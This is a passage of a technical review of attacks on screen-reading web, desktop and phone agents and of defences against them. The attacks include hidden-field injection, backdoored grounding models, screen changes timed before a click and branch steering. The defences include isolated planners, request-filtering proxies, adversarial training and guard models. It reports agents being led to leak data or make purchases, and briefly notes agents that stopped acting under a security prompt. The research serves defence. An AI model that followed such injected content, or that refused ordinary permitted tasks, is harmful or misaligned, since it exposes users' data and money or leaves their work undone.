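WebMIRAGE, the single-picture attack by Han and colleagues, succeeded in 91.9% of 2,250 tasks on average. The agents it targeted choose from labelled elements, so this result is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on models that produce coordinates.

*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) describes an attack that needs no access to the model. It places harmless-looking icons over a screenshot to draw the click away from its target. On the most resistant of the 19 models tested, the attack was 3.5 to 6.9 times as effective as placing icons at random, and it carried over almost unchanged between model families. A user could see the icons but would have little reason to suspect them.

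Grounding models also make mistakes on pages that nobody has tampered with. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang and colleagues tested three models on 390 steps from Mind2Web's pages. Describing an element by its position relative to a neighbour, instead of by name, lowered accuracy by 27 to 56 points, and UI-TARS-1.5 was right only 35% of the time with such descriptions. Setting the browser to 70% zoom lowered accuracy by another 3 to 8 points. A planner that writes "the email field" is therefore likely to get a more accurate click than one that writes "the field below the passenger's name". These errors would also complicate Ye and colleagues' idea of monitoring for unexpected clicks, because many such clicks would happen without an attack.

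### When the screen changes before the click

Both stages can be right about the screenshot and still produce a wrong click if the page changes while the models are working. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. In the classic example, a program checks a file and then opens it by name, but in between, an attacker makes the name point to a different file.

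Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied the problem in web browsers. They write Bind(*a*, *s*) for the element or value that action *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*. The agent is vulnerable when the page changes from *s*c, the state it observed, to *s*u, the state when it acts, and:

Bind(*a*, *s*c) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*u)

This can happen without an attacker. On the Forbes homepage, a late-loading advertisement can cover the spot that an agent is about to click.

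Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine specially made pages and five real websites. In some cases the layout changed, such as when a subscription pop-up covered a link. In others the data changed, such as when a price rose from $500 to $700 after the user had set a limit of $600. In the rest, something expired, such as a one-time password. All ten agents failed every case in which data changed or something expired.

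Seven agents failed all the layout cases, while Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use passed them all. Those three attach each click to an element in the page's code, so the click follows the element if it moves and usually fails if the element disappears. Midscene also reads the page's structure but clicks at coordinates, and it failed.

In two-stage agents, protection against one attack can increase exposure to another. SeeAct's grounder chooses an element, which should help when the layout changes, but it reads HTML, so an invisible field can mislead it. UGround reads no HTML, but it outputs coordinates, and a different element may be there by the time the agent clicks. Ordinary code might combine the advantages by recording which element occupies each position when the agent takes its screenshot, then clicking the element recorded at UGround's coordinates, so that no model has to read the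 page's code. Jiang and colleagues did not test such a design.

A second model call may also lengthen the delay before the click. A fresh screenshot would help the grounder if an element had moved, but the planner's decision could still be based on an old price.

Two other studies from 2026 measured the same problem outside web agents. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, found an average delay of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action over ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. Xu then simulated an attack by changing the screen one second after the screenshot and recorded how often this redirected the agent's action.

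| Change during the delay | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window covers the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| A hidden window appears over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| A transparent layer covers a web page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

The hidden window never captured Qwen's clicks because Xu had positioned it for Claude, and Qwen clicked slightly lower. An attacker who knew which model the agent used could move the window to where that model clicks. Smaller banners and dialogs that did not cover the whole screen never captured a click.

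Of these attacks, the transparent layer is the most like a web attack, since it works inside the browser and sends the user's order form to the attacker. But Xu's attacker can already run programs in the user's session, so could often read or alter the form without involving the agent.

The Android study, *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026), assumes a more convincing attacker, an app that has no sensitive permissions itself but uses the agent's much greater powers. In its example, the user asks the agent to write a note. While the agent is working out where to tap, the notes app opens a shopping app whose "Purchase" button sits exactly where the "new note" button was, so the agent's tap buys something.

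Qian and colleagues tested six open-source agents, whose average delays ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds. Redirecting a single tap worked every time. The attack succeeded on at least 10 of 15 tasks with every agent; some of the 15 needed several redirected taps.

### Whether the planner notices afterwards

After a misplaced click, the planner receives a new screenshot and could detect the mistake, because the real email field would still be empty, as it would be after an EIA leak. A planner that detected this would try again, but a grounder with the VisualTrap backdoor would keep selecting the patch for as long as it stayed on screen. Ye and colleagues scored individual steps, so they did not test whether planners detect the mistake. Repeated failures could make the attack easier to detect than the grounder's normal accuracy on clean screens suggests.

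In the phone study, Qian and colleagues' logs show agents correctly identifying that the wrong app was open. In trials of longer attacks, three of five agents always returned to the original app, and the other two did so 45.7% of the time. By then, the harmful tap had already happened. The original app also belonged to the attacker, so returning to it allowed the next attack to begin. Restricting agents to approved apps made this worse, because they then went back more directly.

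An error can also influence later plans. When an unrelated confirmation dialog appeared, the agents refused it in 59 of 60 trials. They accepted it in 34 of 60 when the attacker's app had first shown a harmless-sounding reason for such a dialog. The paper's introduction describes this as a rise from 0% to 100%, but only one of the six agents changed that much. In other trials, the attacker's app only opened the phone's accessibility settings, and the agents often went on to grant it access without further redirection.

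Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model could compare the result of each action with what the agent intended. They did not test this, and they expect it to be slow and sometimes inconsistent. Because the check would run after the action, it also could not prevent a purchase or take back an email address that the agent had already disclosed.

### Checking the screen just before the click

Jiang and colleagues' main defence acts earlier. While the agent is planning, software monitors the page's code and the size of its elements, and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. They added this check to an agent that had failed all 14 cases and ran each case ten times. No attack succeeded, whereas a warning in the prompt made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click. Planning typically takes around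 10 seconds.

Xu compares screenshots instead. Just before the click, the software looks for changes around the target and across the rest of the screen, and then for suspicious new windows. In the tests with Claude, this stopped all 180 attacks that used windows or banners. It stopped only 1 of the 45 attacks that used the transparent layer, and that was a coincidence caused by an unrelated animation. The layer changes no pixels, so it does not show up in screenshots. Monitoring the page's code would complement this check, but neither study tested the two together.

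Both checks may also cancel harmless actions. Xu saw no false alarms in 30 trials, but with so few trials, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. Xu's software cancels a click if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the target area have changed noticeably. A 300 by 250 pixel advertisement fills 3.6% of a 1,920 by 1,080 screen, so a rotating advertisement could stop the agent on an ordinary website. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with pages that refresh their advertisements. A hostile page could change constantly to prevent the agent from doing anything.

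Neither check would detect VisualTrap, because the page does not change between the screenshot and the click. To catch it, the software would have to compare the element at the chosen point with the planner's description. Xu describes a similar earlier proposal, *Visual Confused Deputy*, in which one classifier examines the image around the click and another examines the agent's written reasoning. Each deployment needs its own record of permitted targets and intentions, which Xu considers too much work for general-purpose agents. A web agent could instead look up the element's label in the page's code, but a hostile page can give its elements any label.

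## Architectural defences: keeping page content away from the planner

A check just before the click can detect that a page has changed, but not that the page has already misled the planner. SeeAct's planner reads a new screenshot at every step, so anything visible on a page can change the plan. Some newer designs prevent this by finishing the plan before the agent reads any page.

### From two models to a fixed plan

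The idea goes back to the dual-LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One language model plans the task and receives only trusted input, mainly the user's request. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted content but cannot change the plan.

Two systems from 2025 applied this to agents that work through text-based tools such as email and calendars. In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the planner writes a complete program in a Python-like language before any untrusted data arrives. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model to extract information from documents. CaMeL also labels each value with its source and permitted readers. Security rules can use these labels, for example, to stop the agent from sending a confidential document to an unauthorised address.

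Fides, by Costa and colleagues, calls the planner again at each step but hides the results of earlier steps behind variable names. The planner can pass a variable to the next tool without reading its contents.

Screens are harder to plan for than email tools because a planner that cannot see the screen has to prepare for anything it might show, such as a closed browser, a cookie notice or a search box in an unexpected place. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that these situations are predictable enough to list in advance. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, writes much longer programs than the original CaMeL did for text-based tools.

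| Average per plan | CaMeL, text-based tools | CaMeL-NOVA, computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

About half the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA plan are fallbacks that do not run on any given attempt.

### How CaMeL-NOVA would book the flight

For the flight from Columbus to Los Angeles, the design works like this:

1. The planner receives the user's request and a list of available functions, but no screenshot or HTML. It writes the whole program, including fallbacks in case a cookie notice covers the page or a field does not respond.
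2. The interpreter starts the program and asks the quarantined vision model to describe the screen.
3. A separate model call compares this description with a statement that the planner wrote in advance, such as "the passenger details page is open". It answers OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and the interpreter takes the corresponding branch.
4. On the passenger page, the program asks the vision model for the coordinates of the email field. If the vision model finds nothing in the screenshot, the program can search a list of the page's elements instead.
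5. The interpreter clicks those coordinates and types the email address, which the planner copied from the request into the program at the start. It then checks whether the screen has changed.

In SeeAct, the screenshot *i* is an input to the planner, π₁(*i*, *T*, *A*). In CaMeL-NOVA, the planner's only inputs are the task *T* and the list of functions *F*:

Π = *P*(*T*, *F*)

The interpreter then works out each action *a*ₖ from the program Π and the values *v* that the quarantined models have returned so far:

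*a*ₖ = Π(*v*₁, …, *v*ₖ)

A hostile page can change the values but not the program.

This design depends on separating planning from grounding. Foerster and colleagues note that a single end-to-end model cannot be isolated this way, because the planner must not receive the screen content given to the grounding model. They still use end-to-end agents such as UI-TARS, but only to describe the screen and locate elements.

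### What the isolation guarantees

The design provides control-flow integrity, meaning the agent can execute only actions and branches the trusted planner wrote, so no text on a page, visible or hidden, can add a step to the program.

This rules out some attacks that worked on SeeAct. The faint text in Relaxed-EIA could not make the agent type out the full request, because no step in the booking program does so and the vision model never receives the request. AdvAgent's hidden text could not replace "Microsoft" with "NVIDIA", because the program already contains the value to type. The program enforces these limits, which SeeAct left to the models' behaviour.

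The protection is weaker when the agent must type something it has read on a page, such as a booking reference. The vision model supplies that value, so an attacker may be able to change it.

Control-flow integrity also does not guarantee that the vision model's coordinates or its description of the screen are correct. A hidden duplicate field might still capture the email address if the program searched the page's elements and found the wrong one. A backdoor in the vision model or a page that changed just before the click could make the click land in the wrong place.

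Some tasks cannot be planned in advance. If the user asks the agent to follow whatever instructions the airline has sent, the planner has to read the airline's message before it can write the steps.

To adapt Fides to screens, Foerster and colleagues made an exception that let its planner read yes-or-no answers, since it could not choose a branch without reading the result of a check. They also limited each task to 15 screen actions, 70 function calls and five uses of any one variable. Even if all 70 calls returned a yes-or-no answer, the planner would receive at most 70 bits, about the size of nine characters of plain text. An attacker could influence those answers but could hardly use them to write an instruction.

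### Branch steering

In a branch steering attack, the attacker deceives the vision model so that execution takes a harmful path already present in the trusted plan. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this with cookie notices, which almost every plan for a web task has to handle. An advertiser disguises an advertisement as a cookie notice. When the program queries the vision model for the button that accepts cookies, the model returns a point inside the advertisement, and the click opens the attacker's site.

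The rest of the program then runs on the wrong site. Each request to find an element applies to whatever page is on the screen, and the planner cannot check which page that is. If the attacker's site imitated the airline's, the agent could type the route, the date and the email address into it without deviating from the plan.

Foerster and colleagues consider data theft harder than redirection because it usually needs a plan that reads private information and then sends it somewhere. A booking plan is an easier target because it already contains the user's data and the steps for entering it.

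The team tested two redundancy checks, in which a second source has to confirm what the vision model reports. The first, DOM consistency, uses another model to compare the proposed click with the page's elements. It flagged 6 of 10 fake notices in ordinary image advertisements. The second, multi-modal consensus, has a model from a different company examine the screenshot and the vision model's answer. It flagged 5 of 10 fake notices in advertisements whose HTML the attacker controlled, which are harder to detect.

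The DOM consistency check also stopped 4 of 17 harmless tasks, and the multi-modal consensus check stopped 3 of 17. Nearly all these false alarms involved real cookie notices. The team had written the checkers' instructions specifically for fake notices in advertisements and found that broader instructions made the agent much less useful.

A second attack altered pixels in an advertisement to change the vision model's answer about another part of the page. On a screenshot of the medical website drugs.com, the program queried the model for the link to a database of natural products. The model pointed to a link for a particular drug and gave the reason that the drug was a natural product. This answer passed both checks, even with settings that strongly favoured security over usefulness. Foerster and colleagues give only a worked example, with no success rate, and the attacker needed the vision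 model's parameters. But the example shows a weakness in checking one model with another, because the second model received a plausible reason along with the false answer.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) tested such attacks on a larger scale. Its benchmark, STEER-Bench, contains 101 tasks in areas such as bank transfers and warehouse logistics. In 74 attack setups, the attacks succeeded 65 times against CaMeL-NOVA and 67 times against an ordinary agent that chooses each action after looking at the screen. Isolating the planner made almost no difference, though most of these attacks were designed to work without adding actions to the plan.

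One group of attacks tried to introduce unplanned actions, which control-flow integrity should prevent, but 89% of these attacks still caused the intended harm against CaMeL-NOVA. The benchmark measures success by what happened in the application, where a planned click in the wrong place can have the same effect as an unplanned action. The interpreter treats a click as the same action whether it opens a menu or confirms a payment, so it cannot guarantee what a planned click will do.

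### Limiting what each branch can send

Chen and colleagues distinguish the choice of what an agent observes, which determines what it can know, from the choice of what it can execute, and therefore cause. CaMeL-NOVA restricts what each model observes. The planner receives the request but not the page, while the vision model receives the page and a short query but not the request. Zingrillo and colleagues' defence, COBRA, also restricts what the agent can execute.

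COBRA checks the requests that the browser sends, because a request shows what a click is about to do. When the planner writes the plan, it also lists, for each branch, which sites the agent may contact, which operations it may perform there and which values may go into certain fields. A proxy between the browser and the internet compares every outgoing request with the current branch's list and blocks those that do not fit. A branch's permissions expire when the agent moves to another branch.

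In the flight booking, the branch for passenger details could allow the email address only in the email field of a request to the airline's booking service. If a fake cookie notice led the agent to another site, the proxy would block the visit. The proxy should also stop the original EIA script from sending the address to an outside server. It could not help if the attacker ran the airline's own server.

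COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in STEER-Bench and wrongly interfered with 4 of 138 harmless runs. The same team designed the benchmark and the defence, and built each group of tests around one of COBRA's components, so a perfect score is less impressive than it would be on someone else's tests. The team also tested COBRA on four existing benchmarks, where it blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks.

COBRA's results on WASP depended heavily on how detailed its restrictions were. When COBRA limited only which sites the agent could contact, it blocked all 5 attacks that sent requests to another site, but all 14 that misused the same site succeeded. In one of the 14, the user wanted to comment on an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects, and the injection made the agent add an access key to a project there. COBRA blocked all 19 attacks once it had a description of the operations that each site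 offers. Two further attacks depended on the wording of a permitted message, which a fixed rule cannot judge.

Few websites publish such descriptions. Zingrillo and colleagues built a crawler that writes them automatically, and its descriptions covered every operation needed for 18 of 25 website tasks. The planner also has to turn the user's wishes into correct limits, which it did in 28 of the 30 cases checked. In one of the other two cases, the limits blocked something the user had authorised, and in the other they allowed something the user had not.

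Prices are a problem for the flight booking. A checkout request may contain only an identifier for the chosen item, not the price on the screen. The proxy could then confirm that the agent was buying a fare from the airline, but not that it was the cheapest one. COBRA would have to rely on the vision model to check that, and the model might confuse the airline's price with one in an advertisement.

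COBRA also asks the user to supply information that it cannot verify itself. When a user wanted an order sent to their saved address, the planner could not tell whether the address on the page was genuine, so it asked the user for it. In one set of tests, the agent completed 10 of 11 harmless tasks after the user typed in the missing value. When the user instead told it to trust the saved record, it stopped safely without completing any of the 11. Many people would be frustrated by an agent that refuses to use a saved address after they have approved it.

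Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to test its AI browser, Comet, before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail account. Trail of Bits traced the problem to a failure to treat outside content as untrusted. If a user asked only for a summary of a web page, nothing in an isolated planner's input would call for a step that opens Gmail. Limits on which sites the agent can open would provide a second barrier.

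### The cost in completed tasks

According to Foerster and colleagues' abstract, CaMeL-NOVA improves small open models' performance by up to 19% and retains up to 57% of frontier models' performance. Both figures come from the OSWorld benchmark and depend on how many attempts the agent gets and which tasks are counted.

The 19% improvement is relative, from 24.4% of tasks for UI-TARS alone to 29.0% with CaMeL-NOVA. UI-TARS alone had one attempt at each task, while the defended agent had up to three. Both scores include 30 tasks that OSWorld cannot score automatically and counts as successes by default.

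| UI-TARS on OSWorld | Alone, one attempt | CaMeL-NOVA, one attempt | CaMeL-NOVA, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 369 tasks, with 30 default successes | 90 (24.4%) | 81 (22.0%) | 107 (29.0%) |
| The 339 tasks with real scores | 60 (17.7%) | 51 (15.0%) | 77 (22.7%) |

With one attempt each and no default successes, the defence reduced completed tasks from 60 to 51, a modest loss for a strong security guarantee.

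Extra attempts also help less in practice than on a benchmark. Foerster and colleagues call their scores over several attempts an upper bound, because they assume that the successful attempt can be identified. When booking a flight, an agent might already have bought the wrong ticket on a failed first attempt.

The 57% is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 109 tasks it had completed in one attempt without CaMeL-NOVA. With the defence, it completed 62 of them when allowed up to five attempts, but only 31 (28.4%) in one.

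Selecting tasks this way can also make the defence look worse than it is, because it leaves out tasks that the agent completes only with the planner's help. Of the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had completed alone, the defended version completed 25 in one attempt. It completed 51 tasks across the full set, so about half of its successes seem to have come from tasks that UI-TARS had failed alone. Foerster and colleagues did not run Claude with CaMeL-NOVA on the full set, so Claude's overall performance loss is unknown. They also limited Claude to 15 steps per task, which kept its undefended score well below the published 58.1%, achieved with 50 steps.

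The planner's skill matters more than the vision model's. On 17 selected tasks, GPT-5 as planner completed 12 in up to five attempts and Grok-4 completed 10, while none of the other seven planners completed more than 6. The team developed its instructions using GPT-5, which may have given that model an advantage. Replacing UI-TARS with a much larger vision model changed the result by only one or two tasks out of 60.

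The drugs.com task shows what a planner has to anticipate. The user asks to browse "the natural products database" while the site is already open, and the right page is several menus deep. GPT-5 planned to search the open site first and the web only if that failed. Gemini 3 Pro's plan had fewer branches and soon moved to a web search for other databases, some of which the model named from memory.

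COBRA's results give a fairer measure of the loss, because the defended and undefended agents used the same models and had up to five attempts each. On 361 tasks from a related benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 184 alone and 140 when it filled both roles in COBRA. Kimi K2.5, an open model, completed 152 alone and 92 in COBRA. Planning without looking at the screen therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by about a quarter with Sonnet and two fifths with Kimi. COBRA restricted only which sites the agent could contact in these tests, so the results do not measure the effect of its more detailed limits.

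### The cost in tokens

Foerster and colleagues counted tokens on the 17 selected tasks. The dollar figures leave out UI-TARS, which the team ran on its own machines.

| Defence | Tokens compared with the undefended agent | Cost for the 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL-NOVA | 1.88 times | $5.40 |
| CaMeL-NOVA with multi-modal consensus | 6.57 times | $18.37 |
| Fides, adapted for screens | 29.6 times | $76.07 |

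These costs for the defended agents cover up to five attempts at each task. Fides is expensive because it calls the planner again at every step, but it completed only one more of the 60 UI-TARS tasks than CaMeL-NOVA in up to five attempts (40 compared with 39).

The consensus check more than tripled the cost of CaMeL-NOVA but caught only half of the fake notices and missed the pixel attack. A developer with a limited budget would probably do better to spend it on limits like COBRA's, which do not require a model to recognise the deception.

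Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), who include several of the researchers behind Fides, observe in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this family of defences can provably block unsafe actions but currently appears costly.

### Comparing an exposed agent with an isolated plan

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) uses a separate planner that receives only the user's request and the list of tools. This planner writes down the actions that the request should need. The system uses this plan as a reference instead of running it, and the working agent still reads untrusted content and decides what to do next.

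PlanGuard then compares each action with this list before the agent carries it out. It allows the action if the tool and its inputs match an entry exactly, and blocks it if the tool is not on the list. If the tool is on the list but the inputs differ, another language model judges whether the difference is harmless, such as "lastweek" in place of "last_week".

On InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks on agents that use text-based tools, PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to zero. The undefended rate was high partly because Gong and Deng had told the agent to obey any command in a tool's output. Exact matching alone also stopped every attack, but it blocked 27% to 38% of harmless actions. Adding the second model lowered the overall false alarm rate to 1.49%.

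Gong and Deng attribute the zero to the structure of the defence, since injected text cannot reach the planner. This argument is convincing for attacks that call an unexpected tool. When an attack changes only the tool's inputs, however, a language model decides whether to allow the action, and it also reads the agent's explanation, which injected text may have influenced.

This weakness would matter much more on the web, where agents use only a few operations. A booking needs clicking, typing and selecting, so an attacker's action would nearly always use an approved operation. The isolated planner could not list the correct element in advance either, because it never receives the page. When EIA diverts the email address, only the field is wrong. PlanGuard's second model would have to detect that from the agent's description of the field, which comes from the attacker's page.

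### Keeping the user's screen from a remote planner

Genuine page content can also be a privacy risk, because a remote planner receives any private details in the user's screenshots. In *GUIGuard-Bench*, Wang and colleagues studied whether software on the user's device could hide these details before the screenshots are sent.

Researchers collected 4,080 screenshots from 241 tasks on Android phones and PCs. Annotators marked each private item, its category and risk level, and whether the agent needed it for the task. The researchers then asked eight models to label the same information.

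| Average for eight models | Android | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly whether a screenshot contained private information | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Found each private item | 52.9% | 13.5% |
| Found the item and labelled it correctly in every respect | 8.8% | 0.6% |

These scores are too low for reliable masking, especially on PCs, where the models missed more than 86% of private items. An item counted as found only if the model located it fairly precisely, so a larger mask might still have covered some of the missed items.

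Hiding private details in screenshots harmed planning less than might be expected. Wang and colleagues masked the details in four ways, including black boxes and replacement text, and compared each model's plans with its plans from the original screenshots. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most consistent, and its plans on Android kept largely the same meaning. Models trained specifically to operate screens were less consistent. The main comparison used recorded tasks and did not test whether the agent would have completed them.

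An isolated planner avoids most of this problem because it never receives a screenshot. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments with UI-TARS, GPT-5 planned remotely while the vision model ran on the team's own machines. But multi-modal consensus, a defence against branch steering, exposed the user's screen again by sending the screenshots to GPT-5 and the page's elements to Claude Haiku 4.5.

The remote planner still receives the request, including the passenger's email address, although it can write the plan without the address. Software on the user's device could replace the address with a placeholder before sending the request, then insert the real one when the interpreter reaches the email field.

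## Training, guard models and warnings in the prompt

CaMeL-NOVA and COBRA require developers to rebuild the agent around a fixed plan. Developers can instead keep the agent's design and try to make a model recognise attacks, which takes less work. They can write a warning into the system prompt, train the agent on examples of attacks, or add a guard model that inspects each page while the agent works. The agent can still plan from the screen, which avoids much of the loss in completed tasks that a fixed plan causes. But all three defences depend on a model classifying page content correctly, and none offers the guarantee that an isolated planner does.

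### Warnings in the prompt

In 2024, Liao and colleagues tried three prompt warnings against EIA, with almost no effect. The warnings told SeeAct that a page might contain injected instructions and that it should avoid elements and actions not normally found on websites.

Liao and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure, but tested neither. The injected text reads like ordinary guidance, so the warning has nothing openly harmful to apply to. The model also lacks a clear standard for what a normal website should contain, so it cannot detect what is out of place. Yang and colleagues' account of SeeAct's lettered list suggests a third reason. If two email fields look alike in the list, a warning does not help the grounder identify the real one.

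Warnings have also failed against cruder attacks. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a warning on VPI-Bench, a set of test pages with openly malicious pop-ups, messages and emails. The warning lowered the average attack success rate only from 33.7% to 33.0% for an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 77.0% to 75.0% for one using Gemini 2.0 Pro.

In *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent private data such as passwords and then attacked the pages it was using. On tasks from VisualWebArena, a security-focused prompt cut leaks from 41.2% to 8.2%. Task completion also fell, from 6.2% to 3.1%, which they call "refusal collapse" because the agent avoided acting at all. But with about 100 tasks, only three fewer were completed, which could be chance. On a simpler benchmark, the same prompt reduced leaks without reducing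 completed tasks.

The prompt may have worked here because the original tasks didn't need the private data. The agent could safely refuse every request for a password. In the flight booking, however, the airline needs the passenger's email address, so the agent has to type it somewhere.

### Teaching the agent whose instructions to follow

Training can change how a model treats instructions from different sources. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSim2Real*, summarise the main methods. The instruction hierarchy trains a model to ignore instructions from less privileged sources, such as a web page, when they conflict with those from the user. StruQ uses reserved markers to separate instructions from data. SecAlign gives the model pairs of answers to the same injected input *x*, one that follows the user and one that follows the attacker, and trains it to prefer the first:

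P(*y*ᵤₛₑᵣ | *x*) > P(*y*ₐₜₜₐcₖₑᵣ | *x*)

Liao and colleagues doubt that a web agent can apply such a priority without exceptions, because it needs some of the instructions on a page to fill in a form. These include text beside a field explaining what to enter and accessibility labels describing what a control does. Hashmi and colleagues also note that the page that may carry an attack holds the values and controls the task requires.

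This objection applies most strongly to a rule that the agent ignore all page instructions. A narrower rule might let a page explain its controls but not give the agent a new task. The agent would then follow a note about the date format but not an instruction to type out the user's full request, so the rule should help against Relaxed-EIA. It would help less against the original EIA, where the false text only describes a field, as legitimate labels do.

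### Training the agent against an attacker

The methods above use attack examples that developers prepare before training. Hashmi and colleagues argue that the agent therefore never faces an attacker that responds to what the agent has learned. Several newer methods train an attacker too. RETA trains one against a fixed copy of the agent, then trains the agent on the recorded attacks. ARLAS trains the attacker and the agent together and keeps testing the agent against earlier versions of the attacker, so that the agent learns to resist new attacks without losing its resistance to old ones.

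Liu and colleagues' method, DMAST, covers screenshots and page structure together. The attacker adds HTML to the live page, which changes both the screenshot and the accessibility tree. Before training, the team measured how much each channel mattered by generating attacks in the same way and delivering them through the screenshot alone, the accessibility tree alone, or both. The agent used Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters and attempted 1,000 episodes in each condition.

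| What the attack changed | Tasks completed safely | Private data leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.9% | – |
| Accessibility tree only | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| Screenshot only | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Both | 15.8% | 35.7% |

Changing the screenshot caused more leaks than changing the tree, and changing both caused almost no more than changing the screenshot alone. The agent had a single stage, so the result does not show how a separate planner and grounder would behave. The team counted a leak whenever private data appeared in the agent's commands. When only the screenshot changed, the false field was missing from the tree, so the agent may have typed some of this data into a field that the attacker could not read.

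DMAST trains a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 in three steps:

1. The model imitates successful runs by the 27-billion-parameter version, in both the agent's role and the attacker's.
2. The team takes correct actions from clean pages and adds attacks to those pages. Another model, which receives both versions, writes reasoning that leads to the same correct action without mentioning the attack. The agent trains on this reasoning.
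3. The model plays both roles against itself, with a different prompt for each, and reinforcement learning updates it according to the rewards below.

| Outcome | Agent's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, data safe | +1 | −1 |
| Task failed, data safe | −1 | −1 |
| Data leaked | −1 | +1 |

Liu and colleagues call this a zero-sum game, although both sides lose when the task fails and the data stays safe. Penalizing the agent in that case stops it from earning a good score by refusing to do anything.

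The team tested the result on unfamiliar tasks against a fixed attacker, the 27-billion-parameter model.

| Defence | VisualWebArena: leaks | VisualWebArena: tasks completed | MiniWob++: leaks | MiniWob++: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 6.2% | 18.9% | 14.0% |
| Security prompt | 8.2% | 3.1% | 7.4% | 15.3% |
| Training against fixed automated attacks | 30.9% | 8.2% | 14.6% | 21.8% |
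| DMAST | 21.4% | 10.2% | 10.8% | 25.7% |
| DMAST and security prompt | 7.2% | 8.2% | 4.5% | 25.0% |

DMAST halved the leaks on VisualWebArena, but the prompt alone prevented more. Combining the two prevented about one more leak per 100 tasks than the prompt alone, too few to count as an improvement. Training mainly helped the agent complete more tasks while resisting attacks. Some of that gain came from imitating a larger model, which by itself raised task completion on MiniWob++ from 14.0% to 19.5%. The completion rates come from pages under attack, so they do not show whether training lowers task completion on clean pages.

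AdvSim2Real measures clean performance, but only for an agent that reads accessibility trees. Hashmi and colleagues train a 4-billion-parameter model inside a simulated web, where another model predicts how each page will respond. One component generates tasks that the agent solves about half the time. An attacker then adds a notice partway through a task. The attacker earns a reward only if the agent had completed that task without the notice and now fails, so it is not rewarded for mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

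| Tasks completed in the simulation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.9% | 81.3% |
| Attackers used in training | 48.1% | 57.5% |
| Kimi-K3, an attacker not used in training | 23.0% | 30.7% |

Training did not reduce performance on clean pages here. The paper reports a 33.6% relative improvement under Kimi-K3's attacks, or 7.7 percentage points, but much of this could come from the agent getting better at its tasks in general. Under these attacks, the agent completed 31% as many tasks as on clean pages before training, and 38% as many afterwards. Its resistance improved only modestly by that measure, and after training it still failed more than two thirds of the attacked tasks.

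Some of those failures may have been unavoidable, because when the simulator added an attack, it sometimes removed controls that the task needed. Hashmi and colleagues also measured only whether the agent finished the user's task, not how often the attacker achieved its own goal. They tested the agent in a real browser too, but only without attacks. Its success rate there rose from 25.6% to 44.4% after the first stage of training.

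DMAST and AdvSim2Real each train one model that reads the page and chooses the action, rather than a separate planner and grounder. Hashmi and colleagues' overview describes no method that trains the two separately. Separate training is practical in principle, and the Apple team behind the iPhone agent already trains its planner by itself, though to improve performance rather than security. SeeAct's planner could be trained on altered screenshots, and its grounder on pages with hidden elements and a correct description from the planner. The grounder might then learn to keep the value chosen by the planner, which AdvAgent's attack made it change. But it could not learn to reject an invisible duplicate field unless its input showed which fields the browser had drawn.

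### Why a guard needs both the code and the picture

A guard model leaves the agent alone and examines the page separately. In the notation used for SeeAct, it receives the user's task *T*, the screenshot *i* and the code *h*, and decides whether the page contains an injection:

*G*(*T*, *i*, *h*) ∈ {0, 1}

A guard that checks only screenshots misses EIA's invisible text, which reaches the grounder through the page's code. An altered product photo reaches the planner without changing the page's text, so a guard that checks only text misses it.

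*WebAgentGuard* introduced a guard that reads both channels and runs in parallel with the agent. WARD, released in May 2026 by an overlapping team, uses the same arrangement with much more training data. Cao and colleagues collected pages from 709 web addresses and 10 imitation platforms, such as email and shopping sites. They created 177,585 samples, about half of them malicious. Each malicious sample is labeled to show whether the injection is in the HTML, the screenshot or both. Many of the harmless samples also contain added text, so the guard cannot just flag anything that looks inserted.

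The guard learns to explain its reasoning, name the attacker's goal, locate the injection and give a verdict. Cao and colleagues trained versions with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, small enough to answer in about 2.4 seconds. The agents in their speed tests took 3.6 to 12 seconds per step, so the guard could usually finish before the agent chose its action. This timing matters for EIA because its script sends the data about a second after the agent stops typing.

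The next table compares WARD with other models on three sets of attacks. EIA places its text in the HTML, the pop-up set uses the screenshot, and VPI-Bench uses the screenshot alone or together with the HTML. The last column is calculated from the accuracy and detection rates that Cao and colleagues report for their own balanced test of 3,000 samples.

| Model | EIA detected | Pop-ups detected | VPI-Bench detected | False alarms on WARD's test |
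|---|---|---|---|---|
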